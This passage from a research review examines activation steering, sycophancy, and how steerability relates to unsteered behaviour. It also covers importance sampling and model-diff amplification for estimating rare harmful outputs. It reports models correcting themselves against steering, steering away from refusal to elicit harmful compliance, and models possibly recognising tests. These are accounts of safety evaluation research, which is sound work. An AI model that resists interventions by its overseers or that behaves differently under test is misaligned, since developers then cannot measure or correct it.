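The researchers propose a shortcut that skips steering and predicts each label mostly from the baseline score. Its labels matched those from the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss. Part of this agreement arises because the baseline is used to define the labels, so it is not strong evidence that baseline and steerability are linked. A better test would take only traits whose scores have plenty of room to rise and check whether those with higher baselines gain more from steering, but the paper doesn't report one.

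The mismatches also show that the labels don't strictly follow the stated cut-offs. In nine of the ten, the researchers labelled a trait natural even though its baseline was below 70. In the tenth, they labelled optimism in gpt-oss steerable despite its baseline of 76.

There were no random or shuffled vectors for comparison, so any push of that size may have produced some of the gains. The coefficients were also raw, so a coefficient of 2.5 may have pushed one model much harder than the other. Averaging over layers further distorts the comparison by penalising a model that responds at only a few of them.

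The judge, gpt-oss-20b, scored its own answers as well as Qwen's, so a preference for its own style could also have raised its baselines and given it extra natural traits. The researchers compared its scores with those of GPT-4.1-mini and found similar trends, but only for three traits and on answers from a third model, so the comparison can't show whether gpt-oss-20b favors its own answers.

Even the baseline scores need careful interpretation, because the researchers chose questions that might bring out each trait. One of the humour questions is "Tell me a joke." A high score on that question is little evidence of how often a model jokes when nobody asks it to. The researchers describe the differences between the two models as exploratory, which seems right.

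### Steering away from sycophancy

The audit steered models toward traits. Most of the evidence that models more inclined toward a trait are easier to steer comes from studies that steer them away from sycophancy. The direction affects how much a model can change, because an already sycophantic model has much more room to become less sycophantic than to become more so.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* compares Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 questions about philosophical views. In each question, the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. Without steering, Gemma agreed 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%. The researchers steered both models with a vector built from examples of sycophancy, and with ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. They chose the steering strength separately for each vector and model.

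| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agreement with the user | 59.7% | 84% |
| Baseline log-odds of agreeing | +1.01 | +3.00 |
| Change in log-odds, sycophancy vector | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Change in log-odds, random vectors of the same strength | −0.22 | −1.10 |
| Change in agreement, sycophancy vector | −8.9 points | −20.9 points |
| Change in log-odds, Judge vector | −0.56 | −1.70 |
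| Change in agreement, Judge vector | −9.3 points | −4.4 points |

Qwen was the more sycophantic model, its response curve was steeper, and the sycophancy vector moved it more than twice as far as the other model. Having more room to move doesn't explain this difference, because log-odds have no lower bound. In this case, the model with the stronger unsteered tendency was also easier to steer, at least by slope.

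Qwen's curve is steeper, but how much steeper depends on how the steering coefficients are scaled. The researchers used coefficients ten times as large for Gemma because its activations are larger. They chose this factor by observing where each model's output degraded.

Qwen also moved a lot when pushed in random directions. Subtracting the average effect of random vectors leaves a fall of 0.66 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen, so most of the gap disappears. More of the gap remains for the three main role vectors, where Qwen's effect after subtraction is about 2.6 times Gemma's. The effects of random vectors also varied so much in Qwen that the sycophancy vector's effect was only about one standard deviation beyond their average, compared with about four in Gemma. By that standard, Gemma's response was much more specific to sycophancy.

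Gemma is also easier to steer by other summaries of the same data. Steering with the sycophancy vector brought its average log-odds down to 0.13, close to even, while Qwen's were still at 1.03. If we defined the threshold as the push needed to make the average even, Gemma's would probably be lower in the study's own units. With the Judge vector, Qwen's log-odds fell three times as far as Gemma's, but its rate of agreement fell less than half as much, presumably because many of its answers moved toward disagreement without becoming disagreements.

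The baseline gap may also be smaller than it looks. Gemma had a 93% bias toward whichever answer was labelled A. The researchers showed every question in both orders, so a model that always picked A would agree with the user exactly half the time, whatever its inclinations. This bias probably pulled Gemma's rate of agreement toward 50%. Averaging the log-odds over both orders should largely cancel it, and Qwen is still well ahead of Gemma on that measure.

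Vectors with the same name didn't always have the same effect in both models. Steering toward the Scientist and Contrarian roles made Gemma less sycophantic, whereas Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from them. The study also provides little evidence about steering the models to be more sycophantic, because roles such as Peacekeeper and Collaborator barely affected Gemma, and Qwen's sycophancy was already near the maximum.

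Two models are too few to establish a trend. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) tested five 8B models on exam questions in which a fictitious expert endorses a wrong answer, using six arrangements of the prompt. Without steering, the models followed the expert between 34% and 96% of the time. Steering reduced this rate in all 30 combinations of model and prompt, with the largest reduction from 96% to 25%. Combinations with higher baseline rates tended to have larger reductions (r = 0.75).

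Much of that correlation could be an arithmetic artifact. If steering halved every rate, the reduction in percentage points would correlate perfectly with the baseline, even though no combination would be proportionally easier to steer. A rate of 34% can't fall by 71 points. The correlation also mixes differences between models with differences between prompts. Prompts alone had a large effect, and every model's rate was higher when several experts endorsed the wrong answer than when one did. The correlation covers only five models, four of which are versions of Llama 3. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for each model on 72 of the 855 items they later used for evaluation, which would tend to make the results look better than they should.

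The ranking of Yang and colleagues' three final models also depends on the direction of steering, since OLMo 3 responded least to upward steering and most to downward steering. Anyone claiming that sycophantic models are easier to steer therefore has to specify the direction.

### Agreement with both sides

The clearest link between unsteered behaviour and steerability comes from *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026), which compared 25 topics within one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each topic, Buchan asked the model whether it agreed with a user's opinion, then separately whether it agreed with the opposite opinion. A model that agrees with both is probably just being agreeable, so Buchan measured sycophancy by the lower of the two agreement rates, which is high only if the model often agrees with both sides.

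Buchan then steered the model toward disagreement. The sycophancy measure predicted how far agreement on each topic fell (r = 0.88). Buchan used the same fitted line to predict the effect on 12 new topics before steering, and the predictions correlated with the results at 0.84.

Headroom can't explain all of this. The model agreed with sycophantic opinions 93% of the time and with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, 96% of the time. Steering cut agreement with the opinions by 89% but agreement with the facts by only 14%. Headroom still explains some of the correlation, because steering can't reduce agreement with a side the model never agrees with.

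Buchan suggests that the measure may reflect how shallow the model's agreement is, which would be useful to know but isn't quite the same as how often the model agrees. On the ethics of zoos, for example, Llama agreed with both sides most of the time (73% and 87%), yet agreement fell by only 24%, compared with a predicted 72%.

A strong correlation across topics doesn't imply one across models. Within a single model, every topic gets the same vector at the same layer and strength, and the same later layers process the result, but all of these change between models. Suppose steering removes half of the sycophantic agreement on every topic in model A but only a tenth in model B. Within each model, the drop is proportional to the starting level, so both correlations are perfect. But if A starts at 40% on average and B at 80%, A falls by 20 points and B by only 8, even though B is more sycophantic.

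In Buchan's results, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a similar pattern of baseline agreement to Llama's, and it agreed with sycophantic opinions 96% of the time before steering. The same steering coefficient that brought Llama down to about 9% brought Mistral down only to 85%. The trend across Llama's topics predicts a fall several times as large. Some of the difference could arise because the coefficient isn't in the same units for both models. But two models with almost the same baseline clearly can respond very differently under the usual procedure.

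The baseline also depended heavily on the prompt. In the main prompt, Buchan told Llama to answer as a friend having a casual conversation. Agreement on the sycophantic topics dropped from 93% to 5% with a neutral prompt, and to 2% with one that asked for an expert's honest assessment. Anyone ranking models by sycophancy would first have to decide which of these situations they cared about.

Similar overall rates can hide opposite tendencies, too. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked trivia questions and then challenged the models' correct answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer 41.8% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B 43.1%. The two gave way to different kinds of pressure:

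| Challenge | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple doubt ("Are you sure?") | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Everyone else says it's wrong | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| The user claims to be an expert | 37.7% | 37.2% |
| The user is upset by the answer | 37.7% | 52.4% |

Llama also dropped its answer without choosing another in 8.2% of cases, compared with 1.4% for Qwen. No single steerability score could describe both models' behaviour, because which model is more steerable depends on the challenge.

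### Is steerability a property of the data?

In an influential early paper, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset used to build the steering vector, rather than of the model. They built vectors from 40 multiple-choice datasets for Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and measured steerability by the slope in log-odds, a measure they introduced. The datasets ranked in much the same order of steerability in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.769. The correlation was 0.586 when they changed the prompts between building the vectors and using them.

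Their terminology can mislead readers interested in propensity. They use "propensity" for the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, with or without steering, and call the response to steering a "propensity curve". Only the curve's point at zero steering describes the model's unsteered behaviour.

The rank correlation also compares only the order of the slopes, not their size. If every slope were twice as steep in Qwen as in Llama, the correlation would be 1, even though Qwen would be much easier to steer. A rank correlation of 0.769 also leaves about 40% of the variation in ranks unshared, so the order can still differ a fair amount between the models.

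For several datasets, steering also pushed nearly half the inputs the wrong way. Some of this came from the answer format. A model might be easier to steer toward "Yes" than "No", or toward option A than B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when they built the vectors. A difference in steerability between two models could come from biases like these.

Researchers have since learned more about what makes a dataset steerable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares 36 datasets, using vectors that each average 250 differences in activations. A vector steers better when the individual differences point in roughly the same direction as their average. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steerability correlates with how cleanly a model's activations separate the two sets of examples. The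 correlation holds across model families and after controlling for major confounders.

These measures are computed from the model's activations, so they depend on the model as well as the data. The same examples can produce a clean vector in one model and a noisy one in another. The 53-trait audit is consistent with this, since its two models had very different counts on generic traits. But they had the same counts in the clinician domain and agreed on which six traits there were natural, and all nine agent traits were natural in both.

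Differences between models can also be very large. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that one steering method needed coefficients over 20 times smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct than for the other two models tested. This gap could arise because the coefficients are in raw units, but Wu and colleagues audited 17 models with steering strength set as a fraction of activation size and still found large differences between families. Vetter and colleagues found that the best misalignment feature in Gemma 3 had nearly four times the effect of the best one in Qwen 2.5.

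The model matters more than the 2024 result suggested, but this is little evidence of a link between steerability and propensity, because a model can represent flattery cleanly whether it flatters often or hardly ever. Tan and colleagues did find that steering vectors transferred better between two prompts if the model behaved similarly under both without steering. The correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, where negative values mean that larger differences in behaviour went with worse transfer), and they compare prompts within a single model.

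### Resistance to steering

A model may also be hard to steer because it corrects the effects of steering as it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain how to do ordinary things while steering them toward an unrelated topic. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it toward human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability that still mentioned Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

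The steering strength was set for each topic so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of its replies and improved its answer in about half of those, or 3.8% of all its replies. The other four models (Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2) each corrected themselves successfully in less than 1% of replies. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 replies.

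McKenzie and colleagues ran two further experiments on how the correction works. In the first, they gave the unsteered model the off-topic opening of a steered reply and let it continue. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. The steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases on the same prompts. Off-topic text in its own reply is therefore enough to make the model restart, without it detecting the steering itself. Continued steering makes restarts less likely and less successful.

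The second experiment examined why the model stays on topic after a restart while the steering is still active. Perhaps any on-topic text would help it stay on topic. Across 447 corrected replies, steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening supplied, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matching length, and 54.5 after a natural correction. Recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model.

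There is some evidence that a model's internal features contribute to these corrections. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 sparse-autoencoder features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic replies. Switching them off reduced successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features that were equally active gave 4.2%, a difference from 3.8% that is within the noise. On 20 new prompts, the reduction was 30% to 45%. Roughly half of the 26 features were more active on off-topic text and the rest on on-topic text. Switching off either half reduced corrections, so the features don't look like a simple detector of off-topic text.

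It isn't clear that larger models resist steering more. The researchers tested only one large model and steered it earlier in the network, at 41% of its depth compared with 48% to 62% for the others. They chose that layer partly because the corrections there were easier to interpret, and steering earlier leaves more layers that can counteract the steering. They also counted only explicit restarts, so a smaller model that returned to the topic without one would have scored zero.

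Such resistance could make a model look less inclined to a trait than it is. If it occurs in only 3.8% of replies, it would hardly move a threshold set at half of replies. But when McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the rate of successful corrections rose to 14.8%. Two models with the same propensity to flatter could therefore have different thresholds if one had a system prompt like that. It is unknown whether the effect carries over to character traits. The researchers favoured concrete topics because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal, and a flattering answer that still addresses the question may give a model less to correct than an off-topic answer about body positions.

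Refusal can also make a model hard to steer. The usual method failed on gpt-oss-20b because the model would not write the "evil" examples, but the audit's researchers made it show the trait by other means, so it had the capacity. Even then it sometimes refused, after writing in its reasoning that it was heading toward harmful content. A steering score for such a model partly measures its safety training, and might change if someone turned the reasoning off.

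Failure to find a usable vector is also not evidence of a low propensity. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that distinguished when their two small models were about to give way from when they were about to hold firm. On the data used to find the direction, AUROCs were 0.81 in an early Qwen sample and 0.71 in Llama. On held-out questions, the best figures were 0.58 and 0.55, close to chance. They had decided in advance not to try steering with any direction that scored below 0.70. A steering audit that used this method would have classed the behaviour as intractable in both models, although each abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one more than 40% of the time.

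## Estimating rare unsteered behaviour from steered samples

Steering can also help researchers estimate how often a model shows a behaviour without steering. They sample from a steered model, where the behaviour is common, and then calculate how often the original model would have given the same answers. This method doesn't assume that a model that is easy to steer towards a behaviour is inclined to it.

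### Importance sampling

Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to a certain prompt, and q(y) the probability that the steered model does. Let h(y) be 1 if the answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline rate on that prompt is the total probability of the answers that show the trait:

rate = Σ p(y) · h(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

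rate = Σ q(y) · [p(y) / q(y)] · h(y)

This is now an average over answers from the steered model. A researcher can therefore draw k steered answers, give each a weight w = p(y) / q(y), add up the weights of the answers that show the trait, and divide by k:

estimate = (1/k) · Σ wᵢ · h(yᵢ)

This is the importance sampling estimator that Angell and colleagues use in their study of tail risks. It divides the sum by the number of all sampled answers, including those that don't show the trait. Anyone who can run the model can easily compute the weights, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

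Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 steered answers, 200 of them flatter the user, and the mean weight of those 200 is 0.00005. Their weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated flattery rate of 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, for the original model. (Dividing by 200 would give 1 in 20,000, which is five times too high.) At that estimated rate of 1 in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 answers drawn from the original model would contain no flattery.

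If all 200 weights were equal, the standard error would be about 6% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 25 million answers to be as precise.

### When a few answers dominate

In practice, the weights are rarely equal, because small differences between the models' token probabilities multiply over the length of an answer. If the original model gives each token of a 200-token answer 95% of the probability that the steered model gives it, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035. At 96% per token, the weight is about 0.00028, eight times as large.

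In the example, suppose 199 of the flattering answers have a weight of 0.00001 and one has a weight of 0.008. Their mean weight is still 0.00005, but one answer accounts for 80% of the estimate. If such answers turn up once per 1,000 on average, 37% of runs will contain none and give an estimate of about 1 in 500,000. A run that contains two will give about 1 in 56,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts:

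relative variance = (1/k) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of steered answers that show the behaviour, and D is the variance of those answers' weights divided by the square of their mean. Stronger steering usually raises r, which reduces the error, but it also tends to raise D. D is 0 when the weights are equal and about 127 with the one heavy answer, which raises the standard error from 6% of the estimate to 80%.

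A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative. It is only 1.6 when the sample includes the heavy answer, a clear warning. But if the heavy answer is missing, the remaining weights are all equal and the effective sample size is about 200, which looks perfect. Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out that this check can't reveal answers that the sample missed.

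Steering may also produce answers that the original model would almost never give. Suppose the steered model flatters by gushing, while the original model, on the rare occasions when it flatters, quietly agrees with a bad plan. The gushing answers get weights near zero, so they waste samples but don't inflate the estimate. If the steered model hardly ever gives the quiet answers, they have very large weights but most sets of samples contain none of them, so the estimate is usually far too low.

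The estimate is still correct on average as long as the steered model could in principle give every trait-showing answer that the original could give. Sampling settings that cut off improbable tokens can break this condition. Even when it holds, an estimate from a realistic number of samples can be far off if the average depends on answers that appear once in a million samples.

### Sycophancy and hallucination

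Angell and colleagues estimated rates of sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by steering each model along its own persona vectors. They used 20 leading questions for each trait. In one, the user calls nine-to-five work schedules outdated and asks whether the model agrees. Another asks about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. They counted an answer as showing the trait if a judge model scored it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence.

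They also used two techniques to limit the weights. Mixing blends the steered and original models' probabilities at every token. If half of the blend comes from the original model, no token can multiply the weight by more than 2. Switching steers only the first part of the answer and lets the original model finish it, so the later tokens don't affect the weight. They searched for the combination of layer, steering strength, mix and switching point that best matched the original model's answers that showed the trait.

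For both traits and both models, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination on these questions. In tests with harmful requests, the researchers steered the models away from refusal instead. Across the study, they report that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and estimated rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Choosing the steering settings takes some extra samples.

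The accuracy figures depend on reference rates from 10,000 unsteered samples per question. A behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear once on average in that many samples, and not at all 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out questions with a reference rate of zero, so they couldn't check the method on the rarest behaviours. They estimate Phi-4's rate of complying with one harmful request at 5 in a trillion. That might be right, but a set of steered samples that missed the model's usual way of complying could give a similar figure.

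### Less favourable tests

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, in five runs of 1,024 samples each.

| Type of request | Reference rate | Estimate | Error | Harmful share of steered samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 31% | 2.3% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 44% | 1.9% |
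| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% | 0.4% |

Plain sampling would probably have given smaller errors than these. The standard error of five plain runs of the same size would be about 9%, 7% and 28% of the true rate. The last column suggests that the steering was at fault, because it was supposed to make harmful answers common, but two of the three types were rarer than in the original model. Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they may not have tuned it as well as its developers did. Still, the results show that the method can fail when the steering doesn't work, even for behaviours that aren't especially rare.

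They also found that steered samples don't carry over well to a broader definition of the behaviour. Using a tiny story-writing model, they estimated how often its stories exceeded a toxicity threshold. The steered estimate was within 3% of the reference. When they lowered the threshold and reused the same samples, the estimate was 58% too low, because the steering had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Samples steered toward lavish praise would probably also underestimate sycophancy if someone later broadened the definition to include quiet agreement.

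Steering vectors may not be the best way to make the behaviour common, either. Yang, Mittal and colleagues instead used LoRA to change the model's weights, and tested the method on events with known probabilities, such as whether GPT-2 Small uses a particular word within 50 tokens. For words with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 samples were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling. Steering vectors optimised in the same way gave smaller gains, and those found by an older search method gave no measurable gain. Using a particular word is a much simpler behaviour than sycophancy, but few other events this rare have a rate that anyone can verify.

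### Model-diff amplification

The interpretability company Goodfire developed a related method for finding rare side effects of fine-tuning. Instead of adding a vector to the activations, Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates the difference between two checkpoints. At each token, both checkpoints produce logits, which are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The method then samples from

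amplified logits = after + α · (after − before)

where "before" and "after" are the logits before and after fine-tuning. With α = 1, the change is twice as large as the one that training made.

In the main experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2 1B on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice, which are more realistic than the all-harmful datasets in most work on emergent misalignment. Each copy was then given an unrelated question from a user who has had enough of her husband. When 5% of the advice was bad, about 1 in 10,000 answers were harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, 1 in 30 were. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common. However, the judge model's standard for "harmful" was fairly loose, and one of the answers it flagged advised building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

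As Goodfire says, this method finds examples of a behaviour but doesn't estimate its rate, and amplified samples overstate how common the behaviour is. In another of its experiments, a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B from 5% of the way through reinforcement learning refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but complied in 1 of 25 with amplification. The fully trained model complied in 1 of 100, so as a forecast, amplification got the direction of the change right but gave a rate four times too high. The result also depends on α, which was 20 here. Anthropic has nonetheless used the method, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes it among the company's interpretability investigations.

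Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use amplification to estimate failure rates. They study fine-tuning that makes a failure rarer, such as training Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, so they amplify in reverse until the failure is common. They choose a level of amplification where the logarithm of the failure rate seems to rise in a straight line, and sample about 1,000 answers there. They use the token probabilities of each failed answer to calculate how quickly that answer becomes more likely as amplification increases. Averaging this over the failures gives the slope of the line, which they extend back to the original models to estimate their failure rates.

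Small errors in the slope change the estimate a lot over that distance. Suppose the failure rate is 12% at a point 5.5 units away from the fine-tuned model, and the slope is 1.5. The estimate is then 0.12 · e^(−8.25), or about 1 in 32,000. With a slope of 1.35, it would be about 1 in 14,000.

Even so, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, for rates down to a few in 100,000. They also applied importance sampling to the same answers, and both methods worked well for one-line pieces of code, where a failure takes only one form. Longer functions can fail in several ways, and in one case the amplified sample contained none of the failing programs that the fine-tuned model itself writes. The importance sampling estimate was then about 1% of the true rate, while the straight-line estimate was 131% of it. Some straight-line estimates were also far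 off, including one at 12% of the true rate and another at five times the true rate. All of these results come from short code completions by one model.

### Comparing models by estimated rates

Importance sampling doesn't need a common unit of steering strength to compare models, because the effect of steering cancels out. Suppose model A, from the first example, gives 200 flattering answers in 1,000, with a mean weight of 0.00005. A researcher steers model B along a different vector, at a different layer and strength, and gets 50 flattering answers in 1,000, with a mean weight of 0.0002. Both models have an estimated unsteered rate of 1 in 100,000. A flattered four times as often under steering, but its answers had moved further from what the original model would say, and the weights correct for that. A poor choice of vector or strength makes the estimate noisier but doesn't change what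 it measures. Ease of steering therefore affects how many samples a researcher needs, but doesn't directly indicate which model is more inclined to flatter.

The estimates still depend heavily on the prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and found that rewording could change the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. Plain sampling confirmed the effect. With 100 attempts per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests but to 61% of the worst paraphrases. To test sycophancy, they used leading questions because ordinary ones almost never produced it. A rate measured on leading questions is weak evidence about ordinary conversations, and it still includes any effect of the model recognising a test.

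A researcher who has estimated the behaviour's rate for many prompts can predict the highest rate among new ones. If 1% of prompts have a rate above some limit, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts exceeds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Angell and colleagues found that such predictions were accurate on held-out prompts. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both the held-out set and the set used to make the predictions.

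The judge's errors can do far more damage here than in ordinary testing. Over many samples, the weights of all steered answers average 1. In the first example, the 200 flattering answers have tiny weights, so the other 800 must average about 1.25. If the judge mistakes one of those ordinary answers for flattery, it adds about 0.00125 to the estimate, which is 125 times the true rate. Researchers should therefore read the most heavily weighted answers themselves.

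Finally, importance sampling requires the probability of every sampled token under both the original and the steered model. Developers can get these for their own models, and anyone can get them for open models, but outside evaluators of a closed model usually can't. Liu and colleagues offer a partial alternative that samples only from the original model. It pauses partway through a batch of answers, makes extra copies of those that seem to be heading toward the behaviour, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to compensate. One version needs only the text and a judge's scores, but its errors on the three types of request in the table were 32%, 46% and 61%, compared with 14%, 16% and 26% for the version that reads the model's activations.
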